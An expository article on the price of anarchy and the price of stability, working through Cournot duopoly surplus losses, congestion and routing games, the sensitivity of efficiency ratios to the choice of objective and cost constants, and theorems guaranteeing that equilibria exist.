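# The price of anarchy and the price of stability: measuring efficiency loss when providers compete

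## Competing providers and Nash equilibrium

When several firms sell into one market or draw on one resource, each pursues its own profit, and the result can be worse overall than what a single coordinator would plan. Game theorists measure this loss with two ratios. The price of anarchy compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best outcome a planner could arrange, and the price of stability compares the best stable outcome with the same benchmark. A stable outcome usually means a Nash equilibrium, and outcomes are usually judged by social surplus.

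### Games without binding agreements

A strategic game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on the strategy profile, which is one strategy for every player. In the markets that follow, the players are mostly providers (firms that supply a service), and the payoffs are profits.

A game is non-cooperative if the players cannot make binding agreements. John Nash distinguished such games from cooperative ones, in which players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. Earlier theory had concentrated on coalitions, whereas *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. Two rival firms may discuss prices, but if no court will enforce what they agree, the non-cooperative model usually describes them better.

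A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each player's strategy is a best response, meaning that it gives that player the highest payoff given what the others do. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) says that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. It then defines an equilibrium as a profile that counters itself.

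That definition does not guarantee a good outcome, as one of the small examples in the 1951 paper shows. Two players each choose between two strategies. If both choose the first, each gains 1. If both choose the second, each loses 1. If they choose differently, the one who picked the second gains 10 and the other loses 10. The second strategy gives a player more whatever the other does (a gain of 10 instead of 1, or a loss of 1 instead of 10), so in the only equilibrium both players lose 1, although each would gain 1 if both chose the first.

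These strategies are pure, meaning that each player makes a definite choice. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player then cares about the expected payoff. In another of Nash's examples, both players gain 1 if they both choose their first strategy or both choose their second, and both lose 10 otherwise. Each way of matching is an equilibrium. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin. Either choice then has an expected payoff of −4.5, so neither player can do better by switching. One game can thus have equilibria of very different quality, which is why the price of anarchy and the price of stability are separate ratios. In any mixed equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to best responses, so all the strategies the player mixes have the same expected payoff. Once mixed strategies are allowed, every game with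 finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium. A provider choosing a quantity or a price has infinitely many options, so that case needs a separate argument.

### Two providers and one market

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed competition in quantities in the 1830s, and the simplest version of his model serves as a running example. Providers 1 and 2 have no costs and offer quantities q₁ and q₂ of the same service. The price settles at 1 − q₁ − q₂, where users buy exactly the total quantity offered.

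Provider 1 therefore earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). With q₂ held fixed, this profit is zero at q₁ = 0 and at q₁ = 1 − q₂, where the price is zero, and it peaks halfway between them. Provider 1's best response is therefore (1 − q₂)/2, and by the same reasoning provider 2's best response is (1 − q₁)/2. Substituting the second into the first gives q₁ = (1 + q₁)/4, so q₁ = q₂ = 1/3. The price is 1/3 and each provider earns 1/9. If one provider stayed at 1/3, the other would earn 5/48 by cutting back to 1/4 or 1/12 by expanding to 1/2, both less than 1/9.

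The providers could do better together. If they agreed to offer only 1/4 each, the price would be 1/2 and each would earn 1/8. But the best response to a rival offering 1/4 is to offer 3/8, which earns 9/64, more than 1/8. Each provider therefore has a reason to break the agreement, and a non-cooperative game has no way to enforce it.

### Social surplus

Social surplus measures what everyone gains together: the value users get from the service minus the real costs of supplying it, including any delay. The demand curve gives the value to users. If users take up a total quantity Q when the price is 1 − Q, and they are ranked from keenest to least keen, then the user at position Q values the service at 1 − Q. Adding up the values of everyone served gives Q − Q²/2.

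At the equilibrium, Q is 2/3 and the surplus is 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9. The social optimum is the outcome a planner in full control would choose. Because supply costs nothing, the planner would serve everyone who values the service, so Q = 1 and the surplus is 1/2. Competition between the two providers therefore achieves 8/9 of the maximum surplus.

This sum leaves out prices because payments between users and providers cancel. In *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, Johari (2004) shows that a user who values the service at U and pays w gains U − w, while a provider that spends C and receives w gains w − C. The total is U − C, whatever w is. Johari also explains why this total should be maximised. If another allocation had a larger total, the people who gained from moving to it could compensate those who lost and still be better off.

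So a high price reduces total surplus only by changing what people do. In the example, users who value the service below 1/3 go without it. Their forgone value is a triangle with base and height 1/3, which accounts for the entire loss of 1/18. If the providers kept charging 1/3 to everyone who pays it now but let the others in free, they would collect the same 2/9 in revenue, and the surplus would be the full 1/2.

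The surplus ratio gives a dollar the same weight no matter who receives it. Johari acknowledges that people with different incomes value money differently, and that a community may care about fairness as well as total surplus. At the equilibrium, users' surplus is 2/9, compared with 1/2 at an optimum where the price is zero. Users therefore lose more than half of their surplus, while total surplus falls by one ninth.

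### Why each provider stops short

*Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) gives two conditions that isolate the cause of the efficiency loss. At the social optimum, every active provider expands until the cost of one more unit equals the price. At an equilibrium, it expands only until that cost equals the price minus its own quantity times the steepness of the demand curve. The subtracted term is the money the provider loses on the units it was already selling, because its extra output lowers their price.

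If provider 1 adds a tiny quantity e at the equilibrium, it earns e/3 on the extra units and loses e/3 on its existing sales. Its rival also loses e/3, because the price falls on the 1/3 it sells. Users gain 2e/3 from the lower price on the 2/3 they were already buying. Society gains e/3 in total, but provider 1 gets none of it and so has no reason to add the units.

Each provider ignores the harm its output does to its rival, which makes it produce more than a cartel would want, and the benefit to users, which makes it produce less than the planner would want. The second effect is larger, so output ends up between the cartel's 1/2 and the planner's 1.

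The shortfall depends on providers taking into account how their output affects the price. Johari distinguishes these price-anticipating firms from price takers, who treat the price as fixed. Price takers with no costs would add output until the price fell to zero, reaching the optimum.

### From two providers to n

With n providers the equilibrium condition is that the price equals each provider's own quantity, since costs are zero and the demand curve has slope one. All the quantities must then be equal. Call the common quantity q. The price is 1 − nq, and setting that equal to q gives q = 1/(n+1). Total output is n/(n+1) and the price is 1/(n+1). The users left out are those who value the service below 1/(n+1), and the value they forgo is half of 1/(n+1)². The best possible surplus is 1/2, so the fraction achieved is

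1 − 1/(n+1)².

| Providers | Price | Fraction of best surplus achieved | Kept by users | Kept by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 88.9% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 93.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 97.2% | 69.4% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.5% |

(The last two columns are also fractions of the best surplus.)

When demand is linear and the n providers have equal costs, equilibrium output falls short of the efficient level by a fraction 1/(n+1). Surplus falls short by only the square of that fraction, because the missing units are the ones users value least. *Efficiency and surplus bounds in Cournot competition* (Anderson and Renault, 2002) shows that, with equal costs, output falls short by at most 1/(n+1) under any concave demand curve, and that linear demand reaches this limit.

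The losses in the table stay small when the demand curve changes shape, but differences between the firms matter more. Corchón Díaz (2006), in *Welfare Losses under Cournot Competition*, notes that seven identical firms facing linear demand lose only 1.56% of the surplus. He considers this a serious problem for the theory, because there would be little point in studying oligopoly if losses were always so small. Over a family of demand curves that includes the straight line, the largest loss he finds with ten firms is 2.2%, against 0.8% for the straight line.

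Tsitsiklis and Xu prove that with a straight demand curve and unequal costs, the fraction of the maximum surplus achieved can fall to 2/3, and no lower. In the running example, the worst case arises when one provider still has no costs and its rival is replaced by a great many small providers, each with a cost of 1/3 per unit. Competition among the small providers drives the price down to almost exactly 1/3. The zero-cost provider sells 1/3 of a unit, and the small ones together sell about 1/3. Price and total output are the same as before, but the small providers spend 1/3 per unit on output that the zero-cost provider could have made for nothing. This wastes 1/9 and reduces the surplus from 4/9 to 1/3, which is two thirds of the maximum of 1/2. Adding competitors therefore helps reliably only if they are about as efficient as the existing firms.

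The same algebra appears in electricity storage. Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, study battery operators who buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, in a market where the price rises linearly with demand. Society gains because flatter peaks lower generation costs. In their worked example, a planner would smooth demand completely and save 1/2. A lone operator moves only half as much energy, because full smoothing would leave no price difference to profit from, and saves 3/8. That is 3/4 of the optimum, the same fraction as for a monopolist in the table. With n identical operators, the guaranteed fraction is n(n+2)/(n+1)², which equals 1 − 1/(n+1)². (Jiang and colleagues state the reciprocal, which is at least 1.) The fractions match because, apart from a scale factor, the operator's profit and society's saving have the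 same algebraic form as Q − Q² and Q − Q²/2.

### Decisions in stages, and crowds of small users

Providers often enter a market or build capacity first and compete for users afterwards. Nash equilibrium is too permissive for such sequential games because it allows a player to deter others with a threat it would never carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out these threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every stage onward, whatever happened before.

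Suppose provider 1 is already in the market of the running example and provider 2 can enter for a fee of 1/10. Provider 1 threatens to offer a full unit if provider 2 enters, which would drive the price to zero. If provider 2 believes the threat, it stays out, and the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But once provider 2 has entered, carrying out the threat would earn provider 1 nothing, while the ordinary equilibrium would earn it 1/9, so the pair of plans is not subgame perfect. Provider 2 expects to earn 1/9, which is more than the fee, and enters. A third provider would expect to earn only 1/16 and would stay out.

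Modeling competition in stages can also change the measured efficiency. If both providers had to pay the entry fee, the surplus would be 4/9 − 1/5, or 11/45. A planner would pay for one provider and have it serve everybody, for a surplus of 2/5. The market therefore achieves 11/18 of the planner's surplus, about 61%, compared with 89% without entry fees. Corchón Díaz analyzes the general case, in which providers decide whether to enter before choosing output, and shows that almost all of the surplus can be lost for some demand curves.

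The other addition is to treat users as a continuous flow, which is easier when there are thousands of them and none has a noticeable effect on congestion. A Wardrop equilibrium is a division of very many small users among services in which no user could get a lower total of price and delay by switching. *Efficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Serna, 2026) illustrates this with a standard road example, in which 4,000 drivers stand in for the flow. Each of two routes has one stretch that takes 45 minutes and another that takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The drivers split evenly and everyone needs 65 minutes. If an instant link is then built between the two congestible stretches, all 4,000 drivers use both stretches and need 80 minutes. Any driver who went back to an old route would need 85, so nobody does, even though closing the link would make everyone better off.

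When providers charge for their services, they set prices first and users then choose among them. For example, suppose a unit mass of users chooses between two services. One is free, but when a fraction x of users choose it, each of them suffers a delay equivalent to paying x. The other has no delay, costs nothing to run, and belongs to a provider that charges p. Users divide themselves so that the delay on the free service equals p, which leaves a fraction 1 − p for the provider and a revenue of p(1 − p). The provider anticipates this and charges 1/2, which maximizes its revenue. Half the users pay, and the resulting revenue of 1/4 is only a transfer from them to the provider. The other half accept delay to avoid paying. Their total delay is also worth 1/4, and it is a real loss that a price of zero would have removed.

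## What the two ratios measure

The two-provider market in the previous section has one equilibrium, so its price of anarchy and price of stability are both 8/9. Many games have several equilibria, and then the two ratios can differ.

Both ratios need an objective, a rule that gives every strategy profile a score. The score can be something to maximize, such as social surplus, or something to minimize, such as total delay, and this determines the form of the ratio.

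| | Objective is a surplus | Objective is a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | lowest equilibrium surplus ÷ highest possible surplus | highest equilibrium cost ÷ lowest possible cost |
| Price of stability | highest equilibrium surplus ÷ highest possible surplus | lowest equilibrium cost ÷ lowest possible cost |
| Range | 0 to 1 | 1 upwards |

For either ratio, a value near 1 means that little efficiency is lost at the equilibrium it measures. Some papers invert the surplus fraction, so that 3/4 becomes 4/3, and readers have to check which form a bound takes. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, consider only objectives that are never negative. If the lowest possible cost is zero, they define the ratio as 1 when the equilibrium cost is also zero and as infinite otherwise.

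A small coordination game shows how far apart the two ratios can be. Two providers each choose a technical standard, A or B, and their services work together only if the standards match. The payoffs to provider 1 and provider 2 are:

| | Provider 2 chooses A | Provider 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 chooses A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Provider 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The objective here is the sum of the payoffs. If both providers choose A, neither gains by switching alone, and the total of 20 is the best possible, so the price of stability is 1. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because a provider that switched alone would fall from 1 to 0, but the total is only a tenth of the optimum. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each provider chooses A with probability 1/11. Either standard then gives an expected payoff of 10/11, and the expected total is 1/11 of the optimum. The price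 of anarchy is therefore 1/10 over pure equilibria and 1/11 if mixed ones count. Replacing the payoff of 10 with a million would bring the price of anarchy close to zero and leave the price of stability at 1.

### One game and a class of games

A ratio such as 8/9 or 1/10 describes a single instance, which is a game with all its numbers fixed. Most results concern a class of games and give the ratio for the worst instance in the class. For a class, the price of anarchy is the ratio at the worst equilibrium of the worst game, and the price of stability is the ratio at the best equilibrium of the worst game.

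The class of games matters because no bound holds for all games. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player's cost is 4 at the only equilibrium but would be 2 if they coordinated. The price of anarchy for total cost is 8/4 = 2. The game can also be written with an equilibrium cost of 4,000 per player and the same coordinated cost, which raises the ratio to 2,000.

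The efficiency guarantee for Cournot competition depends on the class of markets. The two-provider example achieves 8/9. Over all markets with a straight demand curve and any mixture of cost levels, the guarantee drops to 2/3, as Tsitsiklis and Xu proved. Over all Cournot games there is no guarantee, since Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005) observe in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games* that the loss can be arbitrarily high. These results are consistent because a class bound must hold for every market in the class, and a typical market may do much better.

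Enlarging a class can also greatly raise the price of anarchy without changing the price of stability. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) studies road networks used by a continuous flow of drivers. If delays rise linearly with traffic and roads have no capacity limits, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. The paper's example with capacity limits resembles the road network of the previous section. Each of two routes has a stretch with delay x, which can carry at most half the traffic, and a stretch with delay 1. A link with no delay joins the two congestible stretches, and a long detour has delay M.

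- Half the drivers may use both congestible stretches and the link, for a delay of 1 each. They fill both stretches, so the other half can only take the detour. No driver can find a shorter route with room on it, so this is an equilibrium. Total delay is (M + 1)/2.
- The drivers may instead split evenly between the two ordinary routes, for a delay of 3/2 each. This is also an equilibrium, and it is the optimum.

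The ratio of the two is (M + 1)/3, which grows without bound as the detour gets longer, so the price of anarchy is unbounded in networks with capacity limits. Correa and colleagues prove that the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, is still at most 4/3 in every such network.

### How the measures arose

Economists knew that equilibria can be inefficient long before either ratio existed. In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1986; working paper 1983), Dubey argued that when payoffs vary smoothly with strategies, Nash equilibria are generally Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make every player better off. Equilibrium rules out gains that a player can make alone, but it generally leaves some that players could make together. In the duopoly, a tiny cut in one provider's output from the equilibrium level barely changes its own profit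 but raises the price its rival receives, so both gain if both make the cut.

Dubey's result concerns whether equilibria are efficient, not how much efficiency they lose. In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), the computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed a way to measure the loss. They were thinking about the Internet, where users and service providers act without a central authority. They wanted to measure the loss from missing coordination, just as their field already measured the losses from missing information and limited computing power. They noted that earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they used the worst because they were interested in a system that makes no attempt to coordinate. They called their measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the 2009 journal version of *Worst-case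 Equilibria* adopted it because the old term had fallen out of use.

Schulz and Stier-Moses (2003), in *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks*, first studied the best-equilibrium version, for roads with capacity limits. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, gave it its present name (an earlier paper had used "optimistic price of anarchy") and explained why it is useful. Network users usually follow a protocol that in effect proposes a solution to everyone, and each user can accept it or defect. A designer who cannot compel anyone would propose the best outcome from which nobody wants to defect, which is the best Nash equilibrium. In the standards game, an industry body that recommended A would not need the power to enforce it.

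This reading of the price of stability suits pure equilibria, in which no player randomizes. A designer can hardly propose a random choice among outcomes when someone may want to deviate from the outcome drawn. Roughgarden and Tardos note that researchers usually restrict the price of stability to pure equilibria for this reason. The designer also has to find the equilibrium. In the cost-sharing networks that Anshelevich and colleagues study, low-cost equilibria always exist, but finding them is NP-complete, so the problem is believed to have no fast general method.

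### Pareto efficiency, deadweight loss and approximation

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This test needs no objective and no way to weigh one person's gains against another's. It can disagree with the surplus ratio in both directions. A monopolist in the running example charges 1/2 and achieves 75% of the maximum surplus. Any other single price would reduce its profit, so the outcome is Pareto efficient if the monopolist must charge a single price and nobody can pay compensation. In the duopoly, both providers would be better off if each offered 1/4 instead of 1/3. That change is a Pareto improvement for the players alone, but it would lower total surplus from 4/9 to 3/8 because the users, who are not players in that game, would lose more than the providers gained.

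Deadweight loss, economists' usual measure of inefficiency, is the surplus at the optimum minus the surplus at equilibrium. In the duopoly it is 1/18. The surplus ratio is one minus the deadweight loss divided by the best surplus, so either measure can be calculated from the other if the best surplus is known. A market with a ratio of 0.9 and a best surplus of $1 billion a year loses $100 million a year, while a market with a ratio of 0.5 and a best surplus of $10 million a year loses only $5 million.

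The price of anarchy is most similar to the approximation ratio of an algorithm, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had in mind. An approximation ratio compares the optimum with the worst result of a fast algorithm that does not always find the best solution. The price of anarchy is calculated the same way, but the loss comes from lack of control over the players instead of lack of computing time. Both limits can apply to the same problem. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, users with different amounts of traffic choose among identical links, and spreading the traffic as evenly as possible is NP-complete. The denominator is the result of a planner with full control and unlimited computing power, which a real coordinator might not match.

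### The choice of objective

The same equilibrium can be close to optimal for one objective and far from optimal for another. In the Cournot market with equal providers, a planner who cares about surplus or about users would set the price at zero, while one who cares about the providers' revenue would set it at 1/2. Revenue equals profit here because the providers have no costs.

| Objective | Fraction of its best value, 1 provider | 2 providers | 10 providers |
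|---|---|---|---|
| Social surplus | 75.0% | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Users' surplus | 25.0% | 44.4% | 82.6% |
| Providers' joint revenue | 100% | 88.9% | 33.1% |

Adding providers improves the top two rows and greatly worsens the bottom one. Calling a market with ten providers efficient is therefore a claim about surplus. It would be equally accurate to report a price of anarchy of one third, measured by the providers' combined profit. Roughgarden and Tardos caution more generally that selfish play can be expected to do well only on an objective related to what the players themselves want.

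Congestion is usually measured by either the sum of everyone's delays or the load on the busiest link. Suppose there are m identical links and m users with one unit of traffic each, and a user's delay equals the traffic on its link. Putting one user on each link is optimal and is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for every user to pick a link at random. Each user then expects 1 unit of its own traffic plus (m − 1)/m from the others, so total delay is 2 − 1/m times the optimum, always less than twice as much. The expected load on the busiest link, which is 1 at the optimum, is 3/2 with two links, the same as the ratio for total delay. With three links it is 17/9, or about 1.89, compared with 1.67 for total delay. It grows without limit as m increases, roughly as log m / log log m, because with many links, a few will attract many users by chance.

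The ratio also depends on how "busiest" is defined. In this equilibrium, the expected load on any particular link is only 1 and every user's expected delay is below 2, so an objective based on the worst expected delay also stays below 2. But in almost every random draw of the users' choices, some link is badly overloaded, and Roughgarden and Tardos regard the small ratio as arguably a defect of that objective.

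The efficiency ratios for surplus and cost can also differ when they describe the same users. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, a unit mass of users chooses between a service with a fixed delay of 1 and a service whose delay equals the fraction x of users on it. The variable service's delay never exceeds 1, so everyone takes it and waits 1. Splitting the users evenly would reduce the average delay to its minimum of 3/4, so the price of anarchy for cost is 4/3. Let V be the value of the service to each user, measured in the same units as delay. The surplus is V − 1 at equilibrium and V − 3/4 at the optimum. The equilibrium achieves 97% of the best surplus if V is 10, 80% if V is 2, and 0% if V is 1. A bound of 4/3 on the cost ratio therefore implies no bound on the surplus ratio.

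### Constants and the zero point

V matters in Pigou's example because it adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of the ratio. Adding a constant to costs also changes the ratio. If 8 is added to every cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all best responses stay the same, because each player's choice depends only on the difference between its costs under its two strategies. But each player's cost rises from 4 to 12 at equilibrium and from 2 to 10 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy falls from 2 to 1.2. Subtracting 1 from every original cost would raise it to 3.

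Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) build a broader criticism on this in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. They call two games strategically equivalent if each player's costs in one differ from those in the other only by an amount that depends on what the other players do. Players have the same incentives in both games, yet the prices of anarchy can be completely different. The paper's main example is about congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as machines or links, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. An affine cost has the form ax + b for x users. If a and b are non-negative, as the standard theory assumes, the worst equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum.

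Piliouras and colleagues drop the condition on b but still require costs to be positive and rising for one or more users. Their example is a machine that needs to cool down between tasks. The first task takes 1 second and each later one takes 2, so x tasks take 2x − 1 seconds. The intercept of −1 would be the delay with no tasks, when nobody is waiting. They prove that allowing such functions makes the price of anarchy of affine congestion games unbounded, even with two players who have two strategies each.

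One of their two constructions needs only a pair of identical machines. Suppose a player alone on a machine pays s, and two players sharing a machine pay s + a each. Using separate machines is optimal and costs 2s in total. If both players toss coins, which is also an equilibrium, they collide half the time and each expects to pay s + a/2. The ratio is

1 + a/(2s).

For the ordinary cost x, this gives 3/2, and for the cool-down machine it gives 2. The ratio grows without limit as s shrinks relative to a. Piliouras and colleagues set the solo cost at ε² and the shared cost at ε for a small number ε, so the slope is also tiny. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is 50.5.

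The other construction uses only pure equilibria, since the coin-tossing equilibrium may seem a weak foundation. It has four resources, arranged so that the players share exactly one of them under each combination of strategies. Each player's cost is w in one combination, 1 in another, and w + 1 in the remaining two. This is the standards game with costs in place of payoffs. The first two combinations are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is w, which can be any number above 1, and the price of stability is 1.

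A non-negative intercept means that doubling the number of users at most doubles the delay for each of them. Piliouras and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the classical bounds depend on an algebraic convention that means nothing to the players. The cool-down machine breaks this rule, since a second task triples the delay from 1 second to 3. The theorem can thus be read as a finding about congestion that rises faster than in proportion to use, which can plainly make bad equilibria very bad.

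A direct reply to the objection about constants is that costs must be measured from a meaningful zero. Roughgarden and Tardos use the ratio where payoffs have a concrete interpretation, such as money or network delay, and consider the Pareto comparison better suited to payoffs that only rank a player's preferences. If delay is measured in seconds from the moment of the request, adding 8 seconds to every cost describes a slower system. Selfish choices then account for a smaller share of the total delay, so the ratio should fall.

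A similar answer applies to costs that depend on the other players. In Nash's two-strategy example from the previous section, the second strategy gives a player 9 more than the first, whatever the other player does. The game is therefore strategically equivalent to one in which the first strategy always gives 0 and the second always gives 9. The equilibrium is optimal in that version, whereas in the original both players lose 1 when they could each have gained 1. The two games differ only in the harm each player does to the other. A measure of inefficiency is supposed to detect that harm, so it should give the two games different scores.

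The reply does not restore the 5/2 bound for the cool-down machine, whose delays are in seconds from a true zero but still lie outside the standard class. Anyone applying the bound has to check that the measured costs belong to the class, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that curves fitted to real data often have negative coefficients. In a market, the right zero is not always obvious either. Suppose the two Cournot providers have each already spent an unrecoverable 1/10 on entering. Leaving that spending out gives the familiar 89% of the best surplus. Subtracting it from both the competitive surplus and the best surplus gives 11/45 against 3/10, or 81%. The providers' output, the price and the money lost through competition are the same in both calculations.

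The difference measure, which is the money lost, avoids this trouble. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total loss is 4 whether each player's costs are 4 and 2 or 12 and 10. A regulator also needs the difference to decide whether a $20 million remedy is worthwhile. However, the difference depends on the scale of the game, since multiplying every cost by ten leaves best responses and the ratio unchanged but multiplies the difference by ten. If a class includes every rescaled copy of its games and any game in it has a loss, the difference has no upper bound over the class. A guarantee like the 2/3 for straight demand curves, which holds for markets of every size, therefore has no counterpart in money unless the size of the market is capped.

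A difference can also use a benchmark other than the planner's optimum. Piliouras and colleagues compare a player's cost with its safety level, the lowest expected cost the player can guarantee whatever the others do. Suppose ten players choose between two machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on its machine. The optimum puts five on each, for a total cost of 50. If all ten choose the same machine, the total is 100, which is twice the optimum and within the 5/2 bound. Yet each player's cost is 10, when tossing a coin would have guaranteed an expected cost of at most 5.5. The crowded outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since any player could lower its cost to 1 by moving to the empty machine, but it shows that an outcome can satisfy the ratio bound and still leave every player worse off than its safety level.

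## When an equilibrium exists

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are undefined for a game that has no equilibrium. A bound on the pure equilibria of a class of games therefore does not cover the games in that class that have no pure equilibrium.

Three results show that an equilibrium exists in most markets. Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, and a theorem from 1952 covers prices and quantities on a continuous scale. The third result uses potential functions to show that a series of selfish improvements must eventually stop, at which point the market is in equilibrium. A price war between two providers with limited capacity doesn't meet the conditions of any of the three.

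### Finite games and random choices

Suppose an established provider and a newcomer each choose one of two cities. The newcomer earns 1 if they choose different cities and 0 otherwise. The established provider earns 1 if they choose the same city, because it can then take the newcomer's customers, and 0 otherwise. Whichever cities they choose, one of them would gain by moving, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, each expects to earn 1/2 in either city and has no reason to change.

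Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed, in every finite game. Mixed strategies help because they make each provider's choices continuous. A provider choosing between two cities has only two pure strategies, but it can choose the first city with any probability from 0 to 1, and its expected payoff changes smoothly with that probability.

Nash's first proof used a fixed-point theorem by Kakutani, and his 1951 proof used an older one by Brouwer, according to lecture slides from MIT. Brouwer's theorem applies to any continuous rule that sends each point of a bounded region, without holes or missing edges, to a point of the same region. Such a rule leaves at least one point where it was. In one dimension, the rule's graph is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where points stay in place.

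In the 1951 version, the rule adjusts each player's probabilities. It finds the pure strategies that would earn the player more than the current mix, adds each one's extra earnings to its probability, and scales all the probabilities down so that they total 1 again. By Brouwer's theorem, the rule leaves some profile unchanged. That profile is an equilibrium because every mix includes at least one strategy that earns no more than the mix does on average. The rule adds nothing to that strategy's probability, so the probability can stay the same only if there was no scaling down, which means that no strategy earned more than the mix.

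The theorem can fail when providers have infinitely many strategies. Suppose two providers each name a whole number and the larger number wins the market. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because a provider that did not win could switch to a larger number. Randomizing does not help. Whatever probabilities one provider uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always, so in an equilibrium both would have to win almost always, which is impossible.

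### Prices and quantities on a continuous scale

Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published a theorem in 1952 that covers many games with infinitely many strategies. It guarantees a pure equilibrium under three conditions:

- Each player's strategy set is compact and convex. For a range of prices, this means that the range is bounded, includes its endpoints and has no gaps.
- Payoffs are continuous, so a small change in anyone's strategy changes every payoff only slightly.
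- Each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. As a provider moves along its range of prices, its profit may rise and then fall, but it never falls and then rises again.

The proof assigns to each profile the set of all best responses to it. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of points instead of a single point. Under its conditions, some profile belongs to its own set, which means it is a best response to itself. Nash originally defined an equilibrium this way, as a profile that counters itself.

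Compactness and continuity together ensure that a best response exists. A lone provider that can charge any price strictly below 1 has no best price if users would pay any of these prices, because it could always charge a little more. Continuity also keeps best responses from changing abruptly. If a price is a best response to each of a series of rival prices, it is also a best response to the price that the series approaches. Quasi-concavity makes the set of best responses a single unbroken stretch. Without it, a provider might do equally well with a low price and a high one but worse with any price between, and its best response could jump past the point where the two providers would have been in equilibrium. Convexity of the strategy sets matters for a similar reason. Rotating a ring by a quarter turn is continuous but moves every point, because the only point that would stay fixed is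 the centre, which is in the hole.

The Cournot duopoly meets all the conditions. If provider 1 chooses q and provider 2 plays its best response, provider 1's best response to that is (1 + q)/4. This line rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1, so it must cross the diagonal, which it does at q = 1/3. The example also shows why the theorem requires only quasi-concavity and not concavity, a stronger property under which the slope never increases. If the price cannot go below zero, a provider's profit rises to a peak, falls to zero and then stays flat as its quantity grows. The slope increases where the curve flattens out, but there is still only one peak.

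Glicksberg also showed that a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium even when quasi-concavity fails, though the equilibrium may be mixed. *Competitive Pricing Using Model-Based Bandits* applies this result to automated pricing agents that compete by quoting margins. Its main extra assumption is that the margins have lower and upper limits, as they do in most real price lists.

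### Improving moves that must stop

The third argument uses a potential function instead of a fixed point. A potential function is a single function of the strategy profile that moves in the same direction as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Suppose a finite game has one, and players change strategy one at a time, each change raising the payoff of the player who makes it. Every change raises the potential, so the players never return to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many profiles, the changes must end, and they end at a profile where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is a pure equilibrium.

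Robert Rosenthal used this argument in 1973 for congestion games, in which the delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996 and proved that congestion games are essentially the only games with an exact potential. An exact potential changes by the same amount that the player who moves gains. Players in a congestion game want less delay, so the potential goes down with each improvement.

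The potential is the sum of the delays users would face on arrival if they joined each resource one at a time. Suppose four users choose between a fast server, on which each waits x seconds if x users share it, and a slow server, on which each waits 2x seconds. If all four start on the slow server, the potential is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20.

| Users on fast and slow server | Mover's delay, before and after | Potential | Total delay |
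|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | – | 20 | 32 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 → 1 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 → 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 → 3 | 8 | 11 |

When a user switches servers to cut their delay, the potential falls by exactly the delay they save. The switch removes the last term of the old server's sum, which is the user's old delay, and adds a last term to the new server's sum, which is their new delay. After three moves nobody wants to switch. A user on the fast server waits 3 and would wait 4 on the slow one, while the user on the slow server waits 2 and would wait 4 on the fast one. The potential's lowest point is always an equilibrium, but it need not be the social optimum because the potential differs from total delay.

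For a continuous flow of users, the sums become integrals. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2005), in *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*, use this version of the potential to prove that users always have a Wardrop equilibrium once providers have set their prices. In Pigou's example, one service has a fixed delay of 1 and the other has a delay equal to its share x of the users. The potential, (1 − x) + x²/2, is lowest at x = 1, where everyone takes the variable service, which is the equilibrium for selfish users. Total delay, (1 − x) + x², is lowest at x = 1/2.

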